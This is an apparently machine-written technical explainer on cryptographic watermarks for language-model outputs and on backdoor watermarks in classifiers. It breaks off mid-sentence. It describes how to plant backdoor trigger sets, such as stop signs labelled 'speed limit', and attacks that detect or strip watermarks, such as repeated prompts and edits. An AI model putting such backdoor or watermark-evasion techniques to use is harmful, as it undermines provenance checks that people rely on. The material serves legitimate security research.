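# Cryptographic Watermarks for Generative Models and Their Trade-off with Adversarial Robustness

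## What is watermarked, and what a proof of security means

A cryptographic watermark is a hidden signal that takes a secret key to detect and comes with a proof of what it can withstand from any attacker with limited computing power. Many watermarks have no such proof. Their designers test them against the attacks they can think of and report which ones failed, but an attack they didn't test may still succeed. A proof covers every attack that fits a given description, including attacks nobody has invented yet, so the strength of the guarantee depends on which attacks the description includes.

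In machine learning, "watermark" can mean two different things. An output watermark is a keyed signal in the text, image or sound that a generative model produces. A backdoor watermark is a set of secret inputs on which a marked model gives planted answers, so that its owner can recognise the model. The two differ in what is secret, who the attacker is and what counts as success, but their mathematics overlaps enough that they are easy to confuse.

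### A marked essay and a marked classifier

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) starts with a student who has a language model write her homework essay. The company that provides the model wants to be able to recognise the essay later, so it first draws a single secret key at random. The model uses the key when picking words, and a separate detector takes a text and the key and returns yes or no. The detector does not get the prompt, because a teacher checking the essay would not have it either.

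The attacker is the student, or anyone else who can query the model but lacks the key. She might want to know whether the company watermarks its text, but more likely she wants to edit the essay until the detector no longer flags it. An attacker with a grudge might instead want the detector to flag an essay that a classmate wrote without the model.

The company wants its watermark to have three properties. Completeness means that the detector finds the mark in what the model wrote. Undetectability means that no user without the key can tell marked text from ordinary text. Soundness means that the detector almost never flags content made without the key. Christ and colleagues treat soundness as non-negotiable because detectors that rely on rules of thumb have already led to false accusations against students, and more often against non-native writers of English.

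Undetectable outputs require a secret key, because anyone who could run the detector could tell marked text from unmarked text. The company can still publish the key. The outputs then become detectable, but their quality doesn't change, as long as nobody defines quality in terms of the key.

Suppose a company plans to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to read road signs from photographs, and suspects that a rival will copy and sell it. Before training, the company makes a few dozen odd pictures, such as stop signs with a certain pattern of coloured squares, labels each one "speed limit", and adds them to the training data. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) describes this as the standard way to put a backdoor into a neural network. A backdoor is a set of inputs to which the network gives an answer that the trainer fixed in advance. It would be a serious hazard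 in a self-driving car, but Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, use it to detect copies. The owner sends the odd pictures to a suspect model, and if the model gives the planted answers, it is probably a copy.

The secret here is the trigger set, the list of pictures. The attacker is the rival, who is much better placed than the student because he holds the whole model and can retrain it, cut parts out of it or wrap it in filters. He avoids detection if he can answer the trigger set as an honest model would, or if he can tell that a query is a test and refuse to answer it.

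Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, define this as a game between Alice, who owns the model, and Bob. Alice trains a classifier and picks the queries, and Bob receives both and returns his answers. Alice's watermark is good if no Bob within a stated computing budget can answer the queries correctly (unremovability) or distinguish them from ordinary data (undetectable queries). A third condition, uniqueness, protects innocent competitors by requiring that somebody who trains a model independently, with as much computing power as Alice, should be able to answer correctly. The game does not use the planted labels, and the evidence that Bob used Alice's model is that he gets too many answers wrong.

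### Errors, planted and found

An output watermark should leave every single output looking ordinary. A backdoor watermark needs a model that is wrong somewhere, and yet the owner will want to sell it as accurate. Both are possible because accuracy is an average. Formally, a classifier f maps strings of n bits to a label, 0 or 1. There is a distribution D, which says how often each input turns up, and a correct labelling h. The error of f is the probability that it disagrees with h on an input from D:

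err(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)], with x drawn from D.

A road-sign reader with an error of 1 per cent can misread all of fifty chosen pictures if such pictures rarely occur under D. On a finite list of queries, the error is the fraction of wrong answers.

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model err, typically a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. The attacker finds this weakness in a model that its trainer meant to be sound, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that the trainer added deliberately and knows how to trigger. To an outside observer, a trigger image looks much like an adversarial example, because an otherwise accurate model fails on both. A procedure that repairs failures on unusual inputs therefore has no obvious way to preserve the failures that the owner wanted to keep.

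How easy it is to train an accurate classifier depends on how flexible the candidate classifiers are. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold classifier on a line has a cut-off t and gives label 1 to every point from t upwards and 0 to the rest. A single point can get either label, depending on t, but no threshold gives 1 to the left of two points and 0 to the right, so the VC dimension is 1. The VC dimension is 2 for classifiers that separate the 1s from the 0s on a circle with a straight line through the centre.

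When the VC dimension is low, a learner needs only a modest number of examples. Suppose inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and a learner sets the cut-off at the smallest example labelled 1. Its error exceeds 1 per cent only if no example falls within 0.01 above the true cut-off. With 300 examples, the chance of that is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 per cent. Large neural networks are so flexible that such guarantees are of little use for them. Głuch and colleagues give this as a reason for a slightly different set-up, in which D and h are drawn from a known distribution that represents the learner's prior knowledge.

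### The indistinguishability game

"No one can tell the difference" needs an exact meaning, and cryptographers supply it with a game. A sender flips a fair coin to choose one of two distributions and draws a sample from it. A distinguisher, which can be any program within the computing limit, sees the sample and guesses which distribution it came from. Blind guessing wins half the time. The advantage γ is what the distinguisher manages beyond that:

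Pr[the guess is right] = 1/2 + γ.

Suppose a model writes "big" or "large" with equal probability, and a crude watermark raises the probability of "large" to 60 per cent. If the distinguisher sees only one word, its best policy is to guess "marked" when the word is "large" and "unmarked" otherwise. That guess is right 50 per cent of the time on unmarked text and 60 per cent of the time on marked text, or 55 per cent overall, an advantage of 0.05. But if the distinguisher sees a hundred independent choices and guesses "marked" whenever "large" turns up 55 times or more, it is right about 84 per cent of the time, an advantage of 0.34. A serious definition has to allow the attacker many samples because a small bias becomes easier to detect when it is repeated.

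Christ and colleagues' definition of undetectable outputs is generous to the attacker in this way. The distinguisher can freely query the original model and a second model, which is either the original again or the watermarked version. It writes its own prompts and can base each one on earlier replies. Only the key is hidden from it. The watermark is undetectable if every efficient distinguisher outputs "marked" almost equally often in the two cases.

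(Some definitions, this one included, measure the gap between those two probabilities, where others measure the excess over one half. In the one-word example the gap is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, exactly twice the advantage. Głuch and colleagues use the excess in their main text and the gap in their formal definitions, so their constants need some care.)

Undetectability also largely preserves quality, because any efficient test that gave watermarked text lower quality scores would distinguish it from unmarked text. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, use this argument to justify so strict a standard, since nobody can measure quality separately for every use of a model. They concede that a weaker standard could suffice, since a detectable change may be harmless if the text is still good.

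### Efficient adversaries and negligible chances

Marked and unmarked text must differ for a detector to work, but finding the difference takes either the key or an infeasible amount of computation. An efficient adversary is an attacker whose running time is at most polynomial in the security parameter λ, which one can think of as the length of the key in bits.

Such an attacker may succeed only with "negligible" probability, meaning one that eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in λ as λ grows. The function 2^−λ is negligible and λ^−10 is not. At λ = 10, 2^−λ is still the larger of the two, at about one in a thousand compared with one in ten billion, but from λ = 59 onwards it is smaller, by a growing factor. The definition is useful because a polynomial number of attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, still has a negligible chance in total. The difference matters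 in practice to the student's classmates. A detector that wrongly flags one essay in a hundred will accuse about 10,000 honest people in a million. With a false-alarm rate of 2^−40, the chance of even one false accusation among the million is about one in a million.

A pseudorandom function turns a short key into a hidden signal. It is a family of functions, one for each key, that are quick to compute. An efficient adversary who can query one of them, but doesn't have its key, cannot tell it from a function whose every value is random. If the key and each output have 128 bits, ten outputs make a string of 1,280 bits. A random function could produce any of 2^1280 such strings, but the keyed function can produce at most 2^128, one for each key. An attacker with unlimited time could therefore tell the two apart by trying every key, though at a billion billion keys a second this would take some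 ten trillion years. Someone who holds the key can recognise the outputs at once. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) uses a less demanding variant, the weak pseudorandom function, which has to look random only on randomly chosen inputs, not on inputs the attacker chooses.

Embedding a signal in text also requires some randomness in the model's output. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one according to those probabilities. Entropy measures how random that draw is. It is the average of −log₂ p over the possible tokens, weighted by each token's probability p. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of the two has probability 0.99, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If the model is certain of the next token,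 the entropy is zero, and any watermark at that point would change the output noticeably.

Christ and colleagues measure the entropy of a particular text by its empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives exactly that response to the prompt. This can be far below the model's average entropy. For example, a model that replies "Yes." half the time and otherwise writes a long poem, different on each occasion, has high average entropy, but the reply "Yes." has an empirical entropy of 1 bit and can hardly carry a watermark. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) also uses empirical entropy, while *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* averages the entropy over a random position in the text.

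The theorem that every learnable classification task has a watermark, a defence or a transferable attack sets parties with a budget of S against parties with a budget of roughly the square root of S. Both budgets may be polynomial, so classifiers need a finer measure. Głuch and colleagues therefore count logic gates. Any computation on inputs of a fixed length can be translated into a circuit of two-input gates, and the size of the circuit is the number of gates. For example, checking whether two 8-bit strings are equal takes 15 gates, eight to compare the pairs of bits and seven to combine the results. Circuit size also limits how many training examples a party can use, because each example has to be fed into the circuit.

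### What a proof covers

A proof of security covers a specified attacker with specified access, and it nearly always depends on an assumption. In the example of the student's essay, the guarantee of undetectability holds against someone who sees only the model's replies, but not against anyone who obtains the key. Undetectability alone also doesn't protect the watermark from a student who rewrites the essay in her own words. Soundness applies only to text produced independently of the key. Text from a forger who has studied hundreds of marked outputs doesn't meet that condition, so forgery needs a separate analysis.

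The assumption that pseudorandom functions exist is about as safe as assumptions in cryptography get. They exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Practically every cryptographer believes one-way functions exist, though no one has proved it. Christ and Gunn need a stronger assumption, based on the hardness of learning parity with noise, the problem of recovering a secret string of bits from many sums of its bits when some of the sums are wrong. Either this problem must be hard even for attackers who run for far longer than polynomial time, or both it and a second problem, planted XOR, which they describe as non-standard, must be hard for polynomial-time attackers. If someone found a fast way to solve these problems, the proofs would still be correct but would no longer guarantee security.

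The word "robustness" has two meanings here. Watermark robustness means that the owner can still detect the watermark after a stated kind and amount of change. For text, the guarantee might cover an attacker who replaces up to a certain fraction of the symbols. It might instead cover random deletions, which is weaker than covering deletions whose positions the attacker chooses. For a marked classifier, the changes include fine-tuning (further training on new data) and pruning (removing parts of the network), and unremovability is the strict version of watermark robustness. Adversarial robustness means that a model, marked or not, answers correctly or notices the attack when somebody chooses inputs to make it err.

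An output watermark's robustness has little to do with the model's adversarial robustness. The signal may survive heavy editing of the text even if the model that wrote it fails on every adversarial prompt. With backdoor watermarks, the two kinds of robustness conflict, because the owner wants certain errors to persist through anything a thief does to the model, while a defender wants no exploitable errors left.

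## Hiding a signal in the randomness of text generation

A provider can hide a watermark in the random draw that picks each token, without retraining the model. The hard part is altering the draw so that only the key holder can detect the change.

### Favouring half the vocabulary

The simplest method uses a hash function to assign each token a 1 or a 0, and makes the generator prefer tokens with a 1. In ordinary text, about half the tokens have a 1 by chance. Marked text has more, so the detector counts them. Christ and colleagues trace the idea to steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking content, and regard it as essentially the method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), where the preferred tokens form a "green list".

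*Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)* (Wang, 2025) describes the green list as a change to the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. If only "large" is green in the earlier choice between "big" and "large", raising its logit by 0.4 produces the 60 per cent bias. Over 400 such choices, the detector should find about 240 green words, four standard deviations above the 200 expected by chance.

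Kirchenbauer and colleagues derive the green list from the preceding token or tokens, so the favoured half of the vocabulary changes from place to place. But the same preceding words always produce the same green list, so someone who repeats a prompt a few hundred times can measure the bias. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also bound how far marked text departs from ordinary text in terms of perplexity (roughly, how improbable a text is under the model). The scheme is not undetectable, however, so an efficient test of quality might show a difference.

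### Replacing the random numbers

Christ and colleagues do not change the model's probabilities. They first convert the model into one that outputs bits, because a choice between two options is easier to analyse than a choice among a hundred thousand. GPT-4's vocabulary had 100,277 tokens when they wrote, so 17 bits are enough to number each one.

Suppose the next word can only be "tea" (code 00, probability 0.5), "coffee" (01, 0.2), "milk" (10, 0.2) or "water" (11, 0.1). The first bit is 1 with probability 0.3. If it is 1, the second bit is 1 with probability 0.1/0.3, or one third. Choosing the bits in turn gives "water" with probability 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, its original probability, and the same holds for the other three words. The conversion also loses no entropy, because the entropies of the bits add up, on average, to the entropy of the word.

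To choose a bit that should be 1 with probability p, a computer normally draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputs

x = 1 if u ≤ p, and x = 0 otherwise.

The scheme keeps this rule and changes only where u comes from. In the simplest version, the provider draws a long list of random numbers u₁, u₂, … in advance and uses it as the secret key. Each uⱼ still falls below pⱼ with probability pⱼ, so for a user who sees one response and doesn't have the list, the response follows exactly the ordinary distribution, however much computing power she has.

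The detector has the text and the list. It gives each bit the score

s = ln(1/u) if x = 1, and s = ln(1/(1 − u)) if x = 0,

and adds up the scores. A 1 scores highly where u is small and a 0 scores highly where u is close to 1, which is where the rule tends to put them. For example, if u = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the marked model writes a 1 and scores ln 5, about 1.61. Someone writing without the list is as likely to have a 0 at that place, which scores only 0.22. The formula doesn't contain p. This matters because p depends on the prompt, and the detector has no prompt.

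In unmarked text, u has nothing to do with the bit, and the score follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. In marked text the average is

∫₀ᵖ ln(1/u) du + ∫₀¹⁻ᵖ ln(1/u) du = 1 − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = 1 + ln 2 · H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the bit. The second integral covers the case x = 0, with 1 − u renamed as u. A bit that could have gone either way adds up to 0.69 to the average score, and a bit that was certain adds nothing.

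When p = 0.5 for every bit, 100 marked bits score about 169 on average, while 100 unmarked bits average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The gap is about seven standard deviations, and unmarked text would reach 169 about three times in a billion. When p = 0.99, each bit has only 0.08 bits of entropy, and each marked bit adds only 0.056 to the gap on average. Over n bits the gap is 0.056n and the standard deviation is √n, so a gap of seven standard deviations requires 0.056n = 7√n, or about 15,600 bits. At 17 bits per token, that is about 920 tokens, the length of a fair-sized essay.

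The 100 even choices contain 100 bits of entropy altogether, and the 15,600 lopsided ones contain about 1,260. Predictable bits make detection harder because each one adds noise to the detector's total. The entropy a text needs for detection therefore grows in proportion to the square root of its length.

The same calculation also works for a single text. If the marked model wrote a 1, then u must lie between 0 and p, and ln(1/u) equals ln(1/p) plus an exponential variable with mean 1. The total score of a marked text is thus ln 2 times its empirical entropy plus the same noise as in ordinary text. The detector's success depends on how improbable the response was, which is why Christ and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of empirical entropy.

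### Why repeated prompts matter

The provider can use the list of random numbers only once. If it reuses the list, a user who sends the same prompt twice gets the same text twice. Christ and Gunn point out that even with different prompts, a fixed list pushes the first token of every response in the same direction, so some words open responses suspiciously often. The provider could store many lists and pick one at random for each response, but the detector would then have to try them all. If the detector can do this in polynomial time, an efficient adversary can also collect enough responses to notice the repetition. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* offers a practical scheme with an exponentially large variety of responses, but the formal guarantee of undetectability applies to a second, theoretical construction.

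A pseudorandom function computes a number from any input, so the provider doesn't need to store lists. The provider still has to choose an input that the detector can recover from the text. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes what he calls the Gumbel Softmax Scheme, which he proposed while on leave at OpenAI before ChatGPT appeared. In lecture slides from UC San Diego, the input is the last m tokens together with the candidate for the next one. Each candidate gets a number r between 0 and 1, and the model picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p).

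Suppose one word has probability p = 0.75 and r = 0.6, and another has p = 0.25 and r = 0.9. The values of r^(1/p) are about 0.51 and 0.66, so the model chooses the second word. Over random r, the model chooses each word with exactly its own probability. This is because the chosen word has the smallest value of ln(1/r)/p, which is an exponential variable with rate p, and the probability that one of several independent exponential variables is the smallest is proportional to its rate. The detector recomputes r for the tokens in the text and checks whether the values skew towards 1.

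This sampling rule avoids the green list's bias within a single response, as long as no context repeats. But whenever the last m tokens repeat, the numbers repeat too. If the rule were applied from the first word, a user would get the same answer every time she sent the same prompt. Christ and colleagues, who knew Aaronson's project from his blog, understood its guarantee to hold only while no two outputs share a stretch of text of a certain length.

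An attacker can easily arrange such a stretch by asking the model to recite a fixed sentence of more than m tokens and then write "heads" or "tails" at random. If the original model chooses evenly, the probability that twenty attempts all give the same answer is about one in 500,000, whereas the marked model gives the same answer every time. The scheme therefore doesn't satisfy the definition of undetectable outputs, which allows the attacker to write such prompts.

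### Waiting for enough entropy

Christ and colleagues need an input that differs for every response, however the attacker chooses her prompts, and that the detector can read from the text. A random serial number would do, but the provider can't print it in the response without giving the watermark away. Their solution is to use the beginning of the response itself as the serial number, once it contains enough randomness:

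1. The model writes its first bits with genuine randomness. After each bit it adds −log₂ of that bit's probability to a running total.
2. When the total reaches λ, the security parameter, the model fixes everything written so far as the seed r.
3. For every later position i, it computes uᵢ = F(r, i), where F is the pseudorandom function with the secret key, and writes 1 if uᵢ ≤ pᵢ.

The p = 0.99 example has about 1.4 bits of entropy per token, so with λ = 128 the keyed part of equally predictable text starts after roughly 93 tokens. The detector has no record of where the seed ends, so it tries every possible endpoint. For a text of L bits and a seed of i bits, it computes the score of the remaining L − i bits and reports a watermark if the score exceeds (L − i) + λ√(L − i).

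The wait works because a new response reproduces any particular earlier seed with probability at most 2^−λ. When λ is 128, the chance that the next response repeats a seed is still below 2^−88 after a trillion responses. The attacker from the previous example gains nothing by making the model recite old text, because a recited token has a probability close to 1 and adds almost nothing to the running total. The seed isn't complete until the model has made 128 bits' worth of new choices.

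Keeping this total requires access to the model's probabilities. Steganographers usually assume that the sender can only draw samples from a channel, and so doesn't know how much entropy a given message has used. Their schemes therefore either assume something about the channel's entropy or become insecure when it is low. A provider watermarking its own model can see the probabilities, and its scheme stays undetectable even if the attacker asks for an answer with no randomness.

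A second version of the scheme works on extracts. Whenever the keyed text since the last seed has accumulated enough entropy, it becomes the next seed. The detector can then find the mark in any unbroken passage with sufficient entropy, although it must try on the order of L³ combinations of positions. Changing one bit of a seed makes the numbers that depend on it useless, so the scheme tolerates cropping far better than scattered edits.

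### What the theorem guarantees

Write Watₖ for the marked model with key k, Detectₖ for its detector and negl(λ) for a negligible quantity. Undetectability requires that for every efficient distinguisher D,

|Pr[D outputs 1 given Model and Model] − Pr[D outputs 1 given Model and Watₖ]| ≤ negl(λ).

Soundness requires that for every fixed text x,

Pr[Detectₖ(x) = true] ≤ negl(λ),

with the probability taken over the choice of key. Completeness includes a condition on entropy. A scheme is b-complete if, for every prompt and a response x of length L from Watₖ,

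Pr[Detectₖ(x) = false and the empirical entropy of x is at least b(L)] ≤ negl(λ).

Assuming only that one-way functions exist, Christ and colleagues prove that their scheme is undetectable and sound for every language model, and that it is b(L)-complete, where b(L) = (4/ln 2)·λ√L, or about 5.8λ√L.

The proof of undetectability first replaces F with a truly random function. Marked and ordinary responses then have the same distribution unless a seed repeats, which almost never happens. Switching back to F can't noticeably help an efficient distinguisher, because one that detected the change would break the pseudorandom function. Soundness holds because the score of a fixed text is a sum of independent exponential variables, which exceeds the threshold for a given seed with probability at most (4/5)^λ. With λ = 128 and a text of 1,000 tokens, the probability of a false alarm after trying all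 17,000 possible seeds is below one in a hundred million.

The completeness condition requires much longer texts than the earlier examples might suggest. With λ = 128, the theorem applies to a text in which every bit is a fair coin toss only if the text is at least about 546,000 bits, or 32,000 tokens, long. The example with seven standard deviations corresponds to a threshold with 7 in place of λ. A developer could keep a 128-bit key and use such a lower threshold, but the false-alarm rate would then no longer shrink as the key grows, so the scheme would not be sound in the formal sense.

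Christ and colleagues also describe a cruder scheme whose entropy requirement doesn't depend on the length of the text. The model writes a complete response, computes a keyed hash of b bits from it, and starts again until the hash is all zeros. The scheme marks only responses with more than 6λ bits of empirical entropy, which is 768 bits when λ is 128. An unmarked text has an all-zero hash with probability 2^−b, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million requires generating about a million complete responses for each one delivered. They leave open whether a single scheme can combine this modest entropy requirement with efficiency and full soundness.

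### Answers that cannot carry a mark

A provider cannot watermark an answer that the model always gives, such as "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France. If the marked model gave any other answer with noticeable probability, a user could tell it from the original, which violates undetectability. If the model writes "Paris" and the detector flags it, the detector will also flag "Paris" when a person writes it unaided, which violates soundness. The same problem arises at zero temperature, where a model always picks the most probable token, so Aaronson restricts his scheme to nonzero temperatures.

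Watermarks are nearly as easy to detect in answers with only a little randomness. At most 2^t responses to a prompt can have an empirical entropy of t bits or less, because each has a probability of at least 2^−t and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. For t = 10, that is 1,024 responses. An attacker can send the prompt many thousands of times to each model and compare how often each response appears. Christ and colleagues prove that if a sound scheme marks a non-negligible share of responses with at most t bits, an attacker can detect the watermark with a number of queries exponential in t. This attack is practical at t = 10 and infeasible at t = 128. An undetectable scheme must therefore wait for enough randomness before marking text, as theirs does, so nobody can attribute one-word answers or recitations.

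### Low-entropy text

Most real text falls between a fixed answer like "Paris" and a freely written story, with many tokens that are almost certain and a few that are open. The scheme of Christ and colleagues can watermark such text if it is long enough, but detection requires a sufficiently large block to stay unchanged. Watermarks that survive scattered changes have needed far more entropy. They use pseudorandom codes, which are error-correcting codes whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. The general constructions require a constant fraction of tokens to have empirical entropy at least on the order of log |T|, where |T| is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary like GPT-4's, log₂ |T| is about 17 bits.

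Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, reduce the entropy requirement. In a sufficiently long stretch of output, a constant fraction δ of the tokens must each have an empirical entropy of at least one bit, meaning the model gave each of them a probability of one half or less. The other tokens can be completely determined.

The method embeds one bit of a codeword in each token. A secret hash function assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, and the model draws two candidates for the next token. If the candidates have different hash bits, the model writes the one that matches the next bit of the codeword. If the hash bits are equal, it picks one of the two at random. This preserves each token's probability. If a token has probability D, both candidates are that token with probability D², and exactly one is with probability 2D(1 − D). In the second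 case, the token is chosen half the time, since the codeword bit looks random. The total is D² + D(1 − D) = D.

For a token with at least one bit of empirical entropy, the two candidates differ at least half the time, and a random hash gives two different tokens different bits half the time. The model can therefore choose a token that matches the codeword's bit in at least a quarter of cases. In the rest, the token matches by chance half the time, which gives a success rate of at least 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8. If only a fifth of a text's tokens have that much entropy, up to 47.5 per cent of the codeword's bits can be wrong on average, and the code has to recover the signal despite these errors.

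Mazor and colleagues use one hash function for each block of text, because if every token had its own, a single deletion would misalign all the later tokens with their hash functions. Sharing a hash function makes the errors within a block depend on each other, so they prove a weaker bound that holds for at least a quarter of the hash functions. Long outputs contain many blocks, and the detector needs to recover only one.

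How much editing the mark survives depends on which assumption one accepts. If learning parity with noise is hard even for attackers with subexponential running time, or if the alternative pair of assumptions that Christ and Gunn use holds, the mark survives the random replacement of any constant fraction of tokens below one half. The attacker may choose a replacement for each word in advance, such as a synonym, but the occurrences to be replaced must be selected at random, and the replacement can't depend on the context.

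To cover random deletions, Mazor and colleagues also assume that embedding and substitution errors occur independently and with equal probability at every token. They call this rather unrealistic for natural language, where stock phrases alternate with passages that could continue in many ways. A code that withstands both adversarial substitutions and a large share of random deletions would remove the need for this assumption, but nobody has built one over a binary alphabet.

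The last result covers insertions and deletions wherever the attacker chooses to make them. It relies on the non-standard permuted codes conjecture. It also requires enough entropy across a constant fraction of the output, since otherwise the attacker could concentrate edits on the few high-entropy stretches. The share of edits that the watermark tolerates shrinks roughly as δ⁴. If a tenth of the tokens have a bit of entropy, δ is 0.1, so the tolerated share is roughly one in ten thousand multiplied by a further small constant.

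## Pseudorandom codes: keeping the signal after bounded changes

A student who replaces one word in ten throughout an essay will almost certainly damage every seed in the scheme of Christ and colleagues, which destroys the watermark. To survive such edits, a watermark needs enough redundancy for the detector to recognise the signal even when part of it is wrong. Error-correcting codes provide redundancy, but ordinary ones leave a pattern that anyone can find. Christ and Gunn devised pseudorandom codes, which provide redundancy while hiding the pattern.

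### Three algorithms and three conditions

A pseudorandom code consists of three efficient algorithms. KeyGen draws the keys for a security parameter λ. Encode turns a message into an n-bit codeword using fresh randomness, so the same message gives a different codeword each time. Decode takes a string and returns a message, or the symbol ⊥ if it finds no codeword. A channel E is any random procedure that alters strings, and it models the changes to a codeword before decoding. The code must meet three conditions.

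Error correction: for every message m, Pr[Decode(E(Encode(m))) = m] ≥ 1 − negl(λ).

Soundness: for every fixed string c, Pr[Decode(c) = ⊥] ≥ 1 − negl(λ).

Pseudorandomness: for every efficient adversary A, |Pr[A outputs 1 given Encode] − Pr[A outputs 1 given random strings]| ≤ negl(λ).

The adversary may request as many codewords as it has time for. In a secret-key code, encoding and decoding use the same key. In a public-key code, the encoding key can be public, and codewords still look random to anyone without the decoding key. A watermark needs only one message, "marked". Christ and Gunn call a code with a single message a zero-bit code.

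Error correction and pseudorandomness are each easy to achieve alone. Repeating every bit three times turns 010 into 000111000, which survives some errors but doesn't look random. Standard encryption can produce ciphertexts that look random, but they have no redundancy. Adding an error-correcting code to them brings back a visible pattern.

A pseudorandom function gives a partial solution. The encoder writes ℓ random bits, then computes each later bit by applying the secret function to the ℓ bits before it. The decoder checks how often this relation holds. According to Christ and Gunn, the earlier hash-based text watermarks implicitly work this way. With ℓ = 128, each relation involves 129 bits. If 1 per cent of bits flip, about 27 per cent of the relations stay intact, which is plenty for detection. If 10 per cent flip, only about one relation in a million stays intact. A smaller ℓ would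 tolerate more errors, but the opening ℓ bits would start to repeat after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) codewords, and an attacker could notice the repetition.

### The model as a noisy channel

To turn codes into watermarks, Christ and Gunn treat the generative model as a noisy channel. The model uses random bits to produce text. If each bit of the text tends to agree with the random bit used to generate it, the text is a noisy copy of those random bits. The provider can then replace the random bits with a codeword, and the detector can run the decoder on the text.

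Suppose the model wants the next bit of text to be 1 with probability p, and x is the corresponding bit of the codeword. The rule is:

if p ≤ 1/2, write 1 with probability 2px;
if p > 1/2, write 1 with probability 1 − 2(1 − x)(1 − p).

With p = 0.3, the model writes 0 whenever the codeword bit x is 0, and writes 1 with probability 0.6 when x is 1. Since x looks like a fair coin flip, the text bit is 1 with probability 0.3, as it should be, and it matches x 80 per cent of the time. In general, the probability of a match is 1/2 plus the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the text bit always matches x when p = 0.5, but matches only 51 per cent of the time when p = 0.01 and half the time when p is 0 or 1.

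The student's edits add noise to the model's own errors. If two independent processes flip bits at rates a and b, the combined error rate is a + b − 2ab, because a bit flipped twice is correct again. For example, if the model gets 20 per cent of the bits wrong and the student flips 10 per cent at random, the combined error rate is 26 per cent. When both rates are below one half, the combined rate is too, so a code that tolerates any fixed error rate below one half still works after the edits.

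Undetectability follows from pseudorandomness, as in the seeded scheme. Here, each response starts from a fresh codeword, so the provider doesn't have to wait for a seed and nothing repeats across responses.

### Planting sparse parity checks

Christ and Gunn's main construction uses secret parity checks as its redundancy. A parity check is a set of positions, and it holds when the bits at those positions add up to an even number. A check on positions 2, 5 and 9, for example, holds when either none or two of those bits are 1s. In a random string, each check holds with probability one half. The code's secret is a long list of checks that hold more than half the time in its codewords.

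The encoder uses an n × g matrix G of bits. It draws a random string u of g bits and computes Gu, with all sums taken modulo 2. Bit i of Gu is the inner product of row i and u, so if rows 2, 5 and 9 of G sum to zero, then bits 2, 5 and 9 of Gu sum to zero for every u. KeyGen plants checks by making certain sets of rows sum to zero. It first draws a secret matrix P with r rows, each containing exactly t ones in random places, and then draws G at random subject to PG = 0. The number t is the weight of the checks.

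Encode outputs

x = Gu ⊕ z ⊕ e,

where z is a fixed random string that belongs to the key and e is noise, with each bit equal to 1 with probability η. Without e, anyone who knew G and z could recognise a codeword by solving linear equations. Without z, the all-zero string would pass every check under every key, which violates soundness.

Decode removes z and counts how many of the r checks fail. It reports a watermark if fewer than (1/2 − r^(−1/4))·r fail. With 16,384 checks, more than 58.8 per cent must hold. For a string written without the key, 50 per cent hold on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, so false alarms are extremely rare.

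The string z also helps against an editor who reads the text before choosing what to change. It makes the codeword uniformly random and independent of P, so the editor can't learn from the codeword which positions share a check. Christ and Gunn prove that the code withstands every channel that flips at most a fraction p of the bits, for any constant p below one half, provided the channel doesn't depend on the keys.

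### Heavier checks hide better and detect worse

A damaged check still holds if an even number of its bits have flipped. For a check of weight 3 with 10 per cent flips, this means no flips, with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, or exactly two, with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.027. The total is 75.6 per cent. For weight t and flip rate p, the general formula is

Pr[check holds] = 1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2.

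At weight 7 this gives 60.5 per cent, and at weight 14 only 52.2 per cent. With 1,000 checks of weight 7, about 605 hold instead of 500, a gap of more than six standard deviations. With 1,000 checks of weight 14, about 522 hold, which could easily be chance.

Checks of lower weight are easier to find because there are fewer candidates. A codeword of 16,384 bits has about 7 × 10¹¹ possible checks of weight 3, and an attacker can try each one on a collection of codewords and keep those that hold too often. At weight 7 there are about 6 × 10²⁵. For any constant weight, the number of candidates is polynomial in the codeword length n, so Christ and Gunn let the weight t grow in proportion to log n. The number is then on the order of n^(log n), more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. An attacker with this much time, called quasi-polynomial time, can always break the code.

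The decoder's threshold sets an upper limit on the weight. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, found an error in the formula for this limit in Christ and Gunn's overview. For 16,384 checks and 10 per cent flips, the printed formula allows weights up to 11, but the corrected one allows only 7. The asymptotic theorem is unaffected, but anyone who chose parameters from the printed formula would get a watermark that the formal decoder fails to detect.

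### What has to be hard

The proof of pseudorandomness uses two problems, learning parity with noise (LPN) and planted XOR. In LPN, A is a random n × g matrix, s is a secret of g bits, and e is a noise vector whose bits are 1 with probability η. Under the assumption LPN(g, η), no polynomial-time adversary can distinguish (A, As ⊕ e) from (A, u), where u is uniformly random, with more than negligible advantage. Under the planted XOR assumption, XOR(m, t), no polynomial-time adversary can distinguish a uniformly random n × m matrix from a random one in which t secret, randomly chosen rows are constrained to add up to zero.

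Christ and Gunn assume that at least one of the following holds:

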